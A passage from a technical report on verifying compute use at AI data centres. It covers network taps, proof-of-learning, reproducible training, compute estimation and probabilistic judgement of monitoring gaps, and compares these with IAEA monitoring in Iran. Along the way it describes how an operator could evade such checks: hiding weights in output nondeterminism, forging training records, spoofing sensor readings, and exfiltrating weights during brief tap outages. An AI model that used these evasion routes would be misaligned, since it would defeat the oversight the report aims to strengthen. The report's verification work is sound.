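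Taps at the boundary make it hard, though not impossible, to take a trained model out unnoticed, but they do not prevent the training itself. Re-running an AI model does not always reproduce its answers exactly, so an operator could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a 1 TB model this way in under three days. Most of this channel would close if the serving software gave exactly reproducible answers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design, in which the operator has to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would predict a randomly chosen output. A more accurate prediction leaves less room for hidden data.

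Placing the taps around smaller groups of chips would catch more. Cankaya suggests that at sites declared to be serving, the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred chips. Gradients passing between groups would then have to cross a tap where the normal traffic is only prompts, answers and occasional file transfers. The taps would still miss gradients exchanged within a group. Google's pods can link more than 9,000 chips over their own internal network, so a large run could take place in one pod without any gradients crossing a tap outside it.

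Sites that are allowed to train produce too much internal traffic to record in full. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes putting optical splitters on all the links between units and recording one link at a time, chosen at random. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic and cost about 0.2% as much as the hardware. In the 72-hour example, the sample would include about 19 GB from each group even if the operator compressed its updates. A small piece of gradient data is enough to test whether it came from a declared run. Nobody has yet shown that the splitters would work reliably on the fastest links.

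### When the tap was down

The verifier can still use hashes from before the gap to check whether the traffic they cover has been edited. The operator may also have a copy of the traffic from the gap, but without hashes the verifier cannot tell whether anyone has edited it. If the tap kept working and lost only its connection to the verifier, it could store the hashes and send them later, provided it had enough memory.

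The effect of a monitoring failure also depends on the type of tap. An inline tap receives each packet and passes it on, so the link normally goes down if the tap fails. No traffic then crosses the boundary there unless the operator bypasses the tap. The operator has a strong reason to do so, because a site with 100,000 chips earns about $39 million a day from serving at the prices assumed in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. A passive tap splits off some of the light in an optical fibre, so traffic continues as normal if the recording equipment behind it fails. The verifier then has to rely on byte counters and flow summaries.

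Even a very short gap in coverage by the boundary taps is serious. Moving 0.8 TB of finished weights would take 20 seconds at 40 GB a second, or about a minute over a single 100-gigabit link. An operator who had trained a model during an earlier failure of the internal monitoring could copy the weights out during a brief failure at the boundary weeks later. The verifier therefore shouldn't judge a short boundary gap by how much training would fit inside it.

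If the boundary taps worked throughout and only the internal records failed, any model trained in the gap is probably still inside the boundary. Cankaya describes an optional check in which the operator fills the chips' memory and the drives with random data from the verifier, proves that the data are there, and then reloads only declared files. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their drives. It would erase an undeclared model, but also any logs on those drives, so the verifier should copy the logs first.

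Physically limiting the speed of links between groups of chips would work even if every record failed. Scher and Thiergart proposed groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and outside connections just fast enough for prompts and answers. If each group in the example could send only 1 MB a second, sending one compressed update would take about three hours, so the groups could exchange updates only 24 times in 72 hours.

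## What training records, saved checkpoints and finished models can prove

Power, traffic and chip records narrow down what the chips could have done during a gap, but the operator's best defence is to prove what the chips did. If the chips were serving customers, the verifier can re-run a sample of the logged requests. If they were training a declared model, the operator can produce the training record, which contains the data in the order the chips used it, the settings, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier then has to test whether the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next.

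### Proof-of-learning

Repeating a whole training run to check it would take as much compute as the run itself. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) suggested checking only some of the transitions between saved checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed a full procedure in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly so that a company could prove it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own.

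1. During training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each step, along with the settings. The operator also hashes the examples, so the data can stay private until the verifier asks for them.
2. The operator encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. A new model starts from random numbers, so its first weights should have the expected random distribution. If the run started from an existing model, the operator also needs a valid record for that one.
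4. The verifier chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the second checkpoint.
5. The verifier accepts the record if every distance is below an agreed tolerance.

Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the segments where the weights changed most, because they expected errors in a false record to be easiest to detect there. Other researchers later produced false records that passed this check and took less work than honest training.

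Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in *SciCheck*, in which the verifier chooses segments at random after the operator has committed to hashes of the checkpoints. The chance of catching at least one false segment then follows the same formula as for inspecting chips. Checking 29 segments gives a 95% chance of detection if 10% of the record is false, but the verifier needs about 300 if only 1% is false.

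Nguyen and colleagues tested this on models with at most 500,000 weights, re-running ten segments of each record. They caught every record in which half the training was missing and 96–98% of those in which 30% was missing. When 10% was missing, 31–49% of the false records passed, close to the 35% the formula predicts. Detectors that re-ran nothing and used only summary statistics, such as the error at each step, could barely distinguish these false records from honest ones, so a smooth training curve is poor evidence that a run took place.

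Suppose the operator of the example site reports that its 100,000 H100s spent the 72-hour gap training a permitted model with 400 billion weights, at one step a second. If the operator saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the record would have 2,592 segments and take up about 14,500 TB. Storing it would cost about €260,000 at the hard-drive prices Cankaya and colleagues assumed. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could re-run one segment in just under three hours, 29 segments in about 80 hours, and 300 segments in about five weeks. Hourly checkpoints would produce only 72 segments, but the same cluster would need four months to re-run 29 of them.

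### Shavit's variant

A verifier who enforces rules on training has a harder task than a judge in an ownership dispute, because the operator knows the true record and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to fake a convincing one. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier should accept only the original record of the run that produced a given set of weights, or a record very close to it. In Shavit's design, those are the weights whose fingerprint the chip stored.

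When Shavit wrote in 2023, nobody had a method that provably achieved this, and the proposed defences work mainly by making a false record harder to produce. The operator could be required to commit to the settings and data before training begins, and to start every run from random numbers that a known program generates from a short seed, so the verifier can confirm that the run started from scratch. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so the operator has to hand over the hashes without knowing which tests will follow.

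The operator would reveal the record itself only inside a cluster that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would learn whether the record matches its hashes, passes the tests and complies with the rules, but would never see the data or weights.

### Why identical runs differ

An honest re-run may not reproduce a checkpoint exactly, because computers round the result of almost every calculation. The order of additions can therefore change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000.4, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 has no effect either. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001.

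A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and may combine them in whichever order they finish. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of differing results when the verifier's hardware differs from the operator's. Some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Different makes of chip also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

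These differences grow as training continues, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Jia and colleagues measured this on a small image classifier. They compared the error, meaning the distance between the copy and the original, with the distance between two models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights and data order. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and data order gave an error of 95.5%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be.

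The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest re-run but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. This is possible for short segments but not for a whole run. In tests by Jia and colleagues, saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough to keep the re-run error well below the distance between unrelated models. Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance by adding a safety margin to the largest error from re-running segments of the verifier's own training. For one type of image model, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during a segment. Their method still rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of that model, and it accepted one segment that was only partly genuine because the tolerance was loose.

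A tolerance also makes the record less specific. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance. According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), replacing some training examples with others can even leave the weight updates almost unchanged. A record can therefore pass the test without proving which data the operator used.

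### Making training exactly repeatable

If every re-run gave identical results, the verifier would not need a tolerance. In the simplest version, fixing the order of additions makes a computation repeatable on the same type of chip with the same software. *DASH* (2026) describes this as increasingly standard in industry, and according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 works this way. Companies have their own reasons to want repeatability. For example, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, in *OpGuard*, compare training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults that would otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

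Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further and made training repeatable across different makes of chip. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 48 H100s for about a month. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and compare the result with the published one bit for bit. No single machine could repeat the whole run in a reasonable time, so they plan for many volunteers to check different steps.

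This made training about five times slower than with ordinary software on the same cluster. At that rate, a 72-hour run would take 15 days. Open-1B was also a small run, at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula, or roughly 1/2,500 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

| Work made repeatable | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training, on the same type of chip | 7 billion weights, eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% more time |
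| Training, on different makes of chip | 1.61 billion weights, 48 H100s | About five times slower |
| Serving, however the software groups requests | 8 billion weights | 61.5% lower output in the first version, about 34% in a later one |

The figures for training on one type of chip come from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang). They don't cover a common method for large models that splits each layer across several chips. Making that method repeatable with existing software would cut the speed of the links between those chips by 64–89%. The overhead also depends on the software. *DASH* reports losses of up to 37.9% with an earlier repeatable method and speeds up one of that method's slowest parts by up to 1.28 times.

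The serving figures come from *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which calls exact repetition of large models "a *tractable engineering problem*". Checking declared work may not require this overhead at all. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a GPU gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data. Served answers vary largely because the software groups each request with different ones, which changes the order of additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two widely used serving programs gave repeatable results on NVIDIA GPUs unless they used one kind of operation that is now rare. An operator who logs how requests were grouped could therefore let the verifier repeat the computation exactly.

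### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to let a verifier check that a calculation followed stated rules without seeing the data or repeating the work. In principle, an operator could use one to prove that a training run was genuine without revealing the model, even to a shared cluster.

Existing proof methods are far too slow for large runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. The largest training step proved by June 2026 was one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion weights, which took about 250 seconds to prove. At that rate, proving the 260,000 steps of the 72-hour example would take about two years, and the actual time would be longer because each of those steps is far larger. Existing systems also replace the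 chips' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to avoid most of this computation by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. Before training, the operator would publish hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the chips would hash some of their intermediate results, and network taps would hash the traffic between servers. The operator would repeat any step the verifier picked and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the results matched the hashes.

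The paper estimates that the design would slow training by 2–10% and that a first working version would take about three years. Nobody has built it, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover sparse models, reinforcement learning, training across several sites or traffic between chips in the same server, so it would miss much of the work that goes into the newest models.

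### What a valid record leaves open

If the operator's record passes every test with no tolerance, the verifier knows that the recorded computation is genuine. But the calculation gives the same result on any suitable chips at any time, so the operator could have done it a month earlier or at another site. The record also contains nothing about other work. Shavit notes that if companies published hashes of their training records, this would not prove that they had trained no other models.

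Even a record from the right place and time may not account for all of the site's capacity. The 72-hour example run takes 10^25 FLOP, which is what the site can do in that time at 40% utilisation. If the chips could reach 60%, they could have finished the declared run in 48 hours and done another 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the remaining 24. The verifier should therefore ask for evidence of how fast the declared run went before subtracting its compute from the ceiling.

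Commitments that someone outside the company receives can establish when the work took place. A hash of a checkpoint shows that the checkpoint existed by the time the hash arrived. To show that the work did not happen earlier, the operator can order the training data using a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as one from the verifier. Every later checkpoint then depends on that number.

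| Commitment | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Hash of the data, settings and starting weights, received before the gap | The operator had chosen this run before monitoring failed |
| Outside random number used in training during the gap | The steps that follow happened after the number appeared |
| Hash of a checkpoint, received during the gap | The steps that led to it were complete by then |
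| Hash of the whole record, received after the gap | Nobody has changed the record since |

Suppose the operator receives a new random number at noon and sends the hash of a checkpoint at one o'clock, after 3,600 steps of training. Those steps took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to keep all 100,000 H100s at the example site busy for the hour at 40% utilisation. If the operator has no other site that large, most of the example site's chips must have been doing the declared work. The timing can therefore help to show where the training happened, provided the verifier has a reliable count of the operator's other chips.

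The operator could keep sending hashes through many monitoring failures because they are so short. A common type is only 32 bytes long and could be read out over the phone. The operator could also take random numbers from a public source and post hashes to a public ledger without waiting for the verifier's system to recover. Reinforcement learning is less suited to early commitments because the model generates much of its training data during the run, but the operator can still hash that data as it appears.

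Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that if every commitment comes from the operator, the hashes could agree with one another without describing work the chips did. They therefore want an independent witness, such as a network tap that hashes the run's own traffic. They also propose a test at the start of training that ties the run to a particular cluster. These measures would have to be in place before the gap, and the tap would have to keep recording through it. A commitment made only after the gap prevents later changes to the record but does not show when the work took place.

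### Estimating the computation behind a model

Sometimes the first sign of undeclared training is a model that the operator has not mentioned. An insider might hand over its weights, or the operator might release it months after the gap. The verifier can then estimate the computation used to train it with the usual formula of six operations per weight per training token.

The formula is quite accurate when both numbers are known. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The difference comes mostly from long texts, which need extra calculations to relate each word to the others.

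Anyone who has the weights can count them, but cannot tell from them how many tokens the operator used in training. A model with 100 billion weights would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is well below the EU threshold, and 1.0 × 10^25 if it trained on 17 trillion, which is just above it. The estimate also has to count only the weights that each token uses. Kimi K2, a sparse model, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion per token, so counting them all would overstate the computation about thirtyfold.

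If the operator provides documents, the verifier can compare this estimate with one based on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs are guesses. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the operator had broken the reporting rules. They also suggest a third estimate, based on the energy used in training. Such comparisons cannot detect a consistent set of false documents, and a factor of two is too large for a verifier to be sure whether a model close to a threshold is above or below it.

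Without documents, the verifier must rely on the model's performance. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training computation increases, and that this error helps predict scores on other tests. A verifier could therefore infer the computation from the scores. Erben and colleagues describe this as possible in theory and suggest it for spot checks on models that appear far below the threshold.

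Estimates of training compute based on a model's performance are likely to have a margin of error much wider than a factor of two. At the rate of progress Seferis and Fist cite, not knowing whether the operator used this year's training methods or last year's makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of three. Distillation and reinforcement learning can raise scores with comparatively little training, and a model that has seen the test questions will appear more capable than it is.

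Even an exact total would not show how much of the training happened during the gap, because the operator could have started the model months earlier and finished it weeks later. The total is more useful when compared with the operator's verified records. If the model took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the records account for only 10^25, the difference is too large to be estimation error. Under the usual assumptions, the 72-hour gap could explain at most a quarter of that unrecorded training.

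### Ancestry

A verifier who has the weights of two models can test whether one descends from the other. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights, even if they share a design and training data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. If the weights of two models are much closer than those of unrelated models, probably one descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor.

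Similar performance is much weaker evidence of common ancestry. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (September 2026) used the same recipe to train a new version of an open model from scratch, on Google's chips instead of NVIDIA's. It matched the original on test material that neither model had trained on, although the two have no common ancestor.

A related test can check whether a declared run started from scratch. Jia and colleagues compared early weights with the random distribution they should have come from. On average, the test detected earlier training after seven steps for one image classifier and after one step for another, when the models still did little better than guessing. Both models were small by today's standards, but the result suggests that an operator could not simply present a model with substantial earlier training as untrained.

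Ancestry can also help date undeclared training. Suppose the found model descends from a checkpoint whose hash reached the verifier the day before the gap, and its later training appears in no declared record. That training must have taken place after the operator made the checkpoint. If the model turned up a week after monitoring resumed, the verifier would need to investigate only the short period between the checkpoint and the model's discovery. The distance the weights moved gives little idea of how much computation the operator used, because it also depends on the training settings.

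These comparisons work less well after long retraining or major changes to a model's structure. They do not detect distillation, because a student model can start from its own random weights and learn only from the teacher's answers. Someone who can only send questions to a model cannot compare its weights. Developers can hide a watermark in a model, which makes it give distinctive answers to secret questions. Jia and colleagues note, however, that others may be able to remove the watermark or make it ineffective.

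### Training data

The verifier can use a membership test to find out whether a model trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict text they have trained on slightly better than similar text they have not, so the verifier compares how well the model predicts each. The comparison text has to be very similar in subject, style and date. Otherwise the test may only measure which text is inherently easier to predict.

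The difference that a membership test measures is usually small for a single passage that a large model saw once. It is larger for text that appeared many times in the training data, and the verifier can also combine weak results from thousands of passages. The test is therefore better for checking whether the operator used a large private collection of documents than whether it used one page. If the model repeats a long, unusual passage exactly, that is stronger evidence, although the model may have learned the passage from a copy elsewhere.

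An operator can challenge a positive membership test with a training record. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* examined this defence. Because different examples can produce almost the same weight updates, a record that omits the disputed text may still pass proof-of-learning. The verifier then has a test suggesting that the model used the text and a valid record suggesting that it did not. Exact re-execution should leave much less room for dispute, because an almost identical update would fail. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can add with only a few training examples.

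It is just as hard to prove that a company has removed the influence of some data from a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* used the logic of proof-of-learning to show why this claim is not always well defined. If a checkpoint could have come from training with or without the data, no one can tell from the weights which happened.

### What the weights do not record

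The date on a file of weights is unreliable because the operator can change it. The model's answers can sometimes establish the earliest date its training could have ended. If they include details of an event on 5 May, some training must have taken place on or after that day, unless the model found the details through a search tool. The answers can't establish a latest date, because a model whose answers include nothing after April may have been trained in April, or in September on old data.

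Weights also do not identify the site where the model was trained. Different types of chip can round numbers differently, so an exact re-run of the training might indicate which type the operator used. But the verifier would need the full training record to do this, and thousands of sites may have the same chips.

Discarded runs leave no trace in a finished model unless the operator used their results in it. Developers normally try many designs and settings, abandon some runs partway through and keep only the version that worked best. The formula for training computation counts only the run that led to the final weights. If an operator spent a 72-hour gap on three failed experiments, analyzing a model it released later would not reveal them.

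All of these tests also need a model to examine. An operator could keep a model for internal use, and people outside the company would see only the products of the model's work. Failing to find a model is therefore weak evidence that none was trained during a recent gap, although a site where one could have been trained may still have checkpoints, logs and staff who remember the project.

### Deleted and copied weights

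An operator can delete a model in minutes, which destroys much of the evidence about it, but the deletion is very hard to prove. The operator can show that a particular drive no longer contains the file, and the memory-filling check that Cankaya describes could cover a whole group of servers, but neither shows that no copy exists elsewhere. Shavit notes that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer GPUs.

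Copying also makes it harder to tell where a model came from. A matching hash shows that two files contain the same model, but not who trained it or which copy came first. If inspectors found an undeclared model at the example site after the gap, the operator could say that it came from a partner or a public download. The verifier could check this claim by comparing the model with public ones and asking the supplier for the training record. If the supplier had committed to a hash of the weights before the gap, this would show that the weights were not made during it.

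An honest operator is in greater danger of deleting the evidence that would clear it. Companies routinely delete old checkpoints to free up storage, so a verifier who arrives a month after the gap may find only the final one. The rules could require operators to keep all checkpoints from a gap until the verifier has chosen which segments to check. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the verifier choose after each pass through the data and the operator then delete the rest, which takes 5 to 17 times less space than keeping everything. The operator must not be able to tell from the choices so far whether more checks will follow, so they suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability.

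## How to judge a gap that the evidence does not explain

Even after a thorough search, a verifier will often have only a few weak pieces of evidence about a gap, and these may conflict. The verifier has to estimate how much each piece should change the probability that the operator trained a model, and decide what to do if it is still uncertain.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a detector catches 96% of hidden training and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the base rate, the share of gaps that hide training. If one gap in 1,000 hides training, then 100 of every 100,000 do, and the detector flags 96 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other gaps. Only 96 of the 1,095 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of training from 0.1% to about 9%.

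The same calculation works for any kind of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if training took place ÷ chance of it if none did

The odds start at 1 to 999. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 96% ÷ 1%, or 96, which raises the odds to 96 to 999. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 4% ÷ 99%, or about 0.04, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 25,000.

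A channel that was down has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because it would have recorded nothing whether or not the operator was cheating. Its lack of records should therefore not change the assessment. A summary that lists only alarms can obscure this, because a channel that was down then looks the same as one that worked and detected nothing. The failure itself is evidence of cheating only if cheating operators are more likely than honest ones to have that kind of failure.

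| Share of gaps that hide training | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0004% |

Nobody knows the base rate of cheating, because no agreement has run long enough to produce one. Two governments could therefore look at the same alarm and reasonably disagree about whether the operator probably cheated. The verifier could help by reporting the likelihood ratio separately, so that each government can apply its own starting estimate.

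The detection rate is also uncertain because it depends on how well the operator disguised the training. If the detector caught only half of the disguised runs, the ratio for an alarm would fall from 96 to 50, which is still strong evidence. The ratio for no alarm would rise from 0.04 to about 0.5, so the absence of an alarm would only halve the odds that training took place. Disguise therefore weakens the evidence from no alarm much more than the evidence from an alarm.

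### Channels that share a cause

If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability would rise from 9% to 90%. But the same innocent event may set off both detectors. If half of the first detector's false alarms come from a regular batch job that also triggers the second, the second alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2 instead of 96, and the probability rises only to about 15%.

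Quiet channels can mislead in the same way. Three independent detectors that each miss 4% of hidden runs would all miss about one hidden run in 16,000. But if all three send their readings through the operator's software, and 2% of cheating operators can falsify those readings, at least one hidden run in 50 would escape all three, however good the detectors are.

Failures can share a cause too. If three instruments each fail on one day in 100, a verifier who assumes they are independent will expect all three to fail on the same day once in a million days, and will suspect sabotage when they do. If one power supply feeds all three, they could fail together several times a year. Before multiplying any ratios, the verifier should therefore list what the channels have in common, such as power, clocks, software, storage and maintenance staff, and count channels that share a weakness as little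 more than one.

### The 72-hour gap with billing data only

Suppose the only record from the 72-hour gap is the utility's billing meter, which shows the example site drawing a steady 110 MW. This is good evidence that the chips were on and busy, but it does not lower the ceiling of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Serving could use the same energy as training, so the likelihood ratio of the energy total between the two is close to 1.

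The lack of a night-time fall in power is weak evidence of training. If 90% of training runs and 30% of serving sites would show this pattern, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability of training rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Those percentages are guesses, as nobody has measured them. The verifier can say that the site was running and had the capacity to reach the EU threshold, but remains about as uncertain as before about whether it trained anything.

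### The same gap with a fast meter and switch counters

Now suppose that the verifier's own power meter kept storing two readings a second and copies of the network counters survived. The meter's detector raised no alarm in any of the 864 five-minute periods. According to the counters, each group of 256 chips exchanged 25 TB with systems outside the group, about as much as serving would produce.

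In simulation, this kind of detector caught 87% of even the best-disguised training within a day. The absence of an alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.13 and lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,700. The counters give a firmer limit. For the model with 400 billion weights, 25 TB is enough for 16 steps of ordinary training. With the most heavily compressed updates researchers have used in a large run, it would be enough for about 13% of the full run, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but only if the chips had served no customers.

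If one hidden run in ten could keep the counter readings that low, and the counter and meter records were independent, together they would lower the probability to about 1 in 77,000. But a single change in training method might weaken both signals. If every run that escaped the counters also escaped the meter, the probability would be 1 in 10,000. The verifier should report this range, not just the lower figure.

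Neither record rules out training inside a single group. In 72 hours at 40% utilisation, 256 chips could do about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 50 times the computation used in the Tülu fine-tuning stage.

An alarm from the meter would be harder to interpret. In tests on simulated serving, the false-alarm rate was about one in 1,000, which would put the probability of training after an alarm at 47%. But some innocent loads set off the detector almost every time. If one serving site in 100 ran such a load, the probability would be only about 7%, and it would be lower still if the counters showed little traffic between groups. If they instead showed hundreds of thousands of terabytes passing between groups, an innocent explanation would be very hard to find.

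| Claim about the 72 hours | Billing data only | Quiet fast meter and counters as well |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were switched off | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Training used no more than about 10^25 FLOP | Supported by the chip count | Supported |
| No large conventional training run took place | Not supported | Strongly supported, if the counters are genuine |
| Nobody fine-tuned an existing model | Not supported | Not supported |
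| The operator broke the rules | Not supported | Not supported |

### Monitoring gaps in Iran

Nuclear inspectors have had to make such judgements in Iran since 2021. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, tries to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where monitored items are and what their owners have done with them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it had more cameras and other instruments in Iran than the country's basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to withdraw from its commitments a year later.

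In February 2021, Iran announced that it would stop the extra monitoring. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes a temporary compromise in which the instruments would keep recording and Iran would store the data, so that inspectors could recover it if the deal resumed. The arrangement formally lapsed in June, although Iranian officials indicated informally that the equipment was still running. Equipment that did not transmit to Vienna needed servicing every three months, and by September Iran had not allowed the servicing. The agency reported that its confidence had "significantly further declined".

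The agency had also lost some of the data. On 23 June 2021, an incident damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the agency's four cameras and let inspectors see them in September. One was in pieces, and its storage medium and recording unit were missing. Iran blamed Israel for sabotage, according to Daily Sabah, and treated the workshop as a crime scene, which delayed new cameras until December. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said "We have doubts" when asked about the missing recording. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* had warned that the gap would encourage speculation that Iran had diverted centrifuge parts. The agency could neither confirm nor reject that Iran had done so.

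In June 2022, Iran had the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) remove all the equipment it had installed under the nuclear deal, including 27 cameras. As the removal began, the IAEA estimated in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks. After 12 weeks, it wrote that it would need all of Iran's records, extra inspections and proof that the sealed recordings were complete, and that "considerable challenges would remain" even then. By November, it expected that a new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain, more so the longer the gap lasted. It also could not assume that activity during the gap had stayed at the level inspectors had seen before.

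Until June 2025, inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants, so they could keep checking the uranium itself. On 12 June, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the first such finding in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

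The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) distinguishes between two gaps in the agency's knowledge. The agency had lost track of the uranium stock, a loss that urgently needed to be addressed. It had also lost track of the production and stock of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore that knowledge. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that and estimated the other 8 kg from information that Iran had supplied and the plants' past output. Compute monitors could similarly use a site's known capacity to bridge a short gap. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) notes that the agency aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, so its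 checks were already overdue by the end of July.

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. In February 2026, Iran wrote that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA saw vehicles in satellite images near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not go in. New attacks began on 28 February. By June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had returned to only one declared site during the reporting period, the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not verify the size of the uranium stock, the number of centrifuges or whether enrichment had stopped.

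The position had not improved by November. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report on a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but repeated its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed.

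Throughout these reports, the agency distinguished what it could not verify from what Iran had done. In January 2026, it told Iran that without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that no diversion had taken place. That is a much weaker statement than accusing Iran of diversion, and it matches the evidence. A verifier of AI chips should describe a gap in the same way.

### What inspectors can re-establish

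If Iran reopened its sites, inspectors could weigh the uranium and measure its enrichment. Because the material can be in only one place at a time, finding all 440.9 kg where the agency expected it would be strong evidence that nobody had diverted that stock, even after more than a year without monitoring. Inspectors could also detect a shortfall, although damage from the attacks might make it hard to explain. Past centrifuge production is harder to verify because inspectors can count the machines they are shown but cannot know how many others Iran made while no camera was running.

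After a gap, an inspector can count chips, much as they could count uranium, check their serial numbers and establish a new baseline within days. The computation the chips performed is harder to reconstruct, as past centrifuge production is, and it leaves even less evidence because a chip that trained a model looks the same as one that didn't.

| Item | Can inspectors re-establish it? |
|---|---|
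| Declared uranium | Yes, by weighing and sampling it, if they get access |
| Past centrifuge production | Only partly, from records and the machines they find |
| Chips at a known site | Yes, by counting them and checking serial numbers |
| Computation during the gap | Only as a range, from surviving records |
| Models trained during the gap | No, because the operator can copy or delete the weights |

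Weights are the hardest of these to account for. Gaps in compute monitoring also become serious sooner than gaps in nuclear monitoring. The IAEA thought it might bridge an interruption of three to four weeks, but the example site could reach 10^25 FLOP in 70 hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which the site could reach in seven hours. The treaty would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP, which the site could reach in about four minutes.

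### Accepting a stated margin

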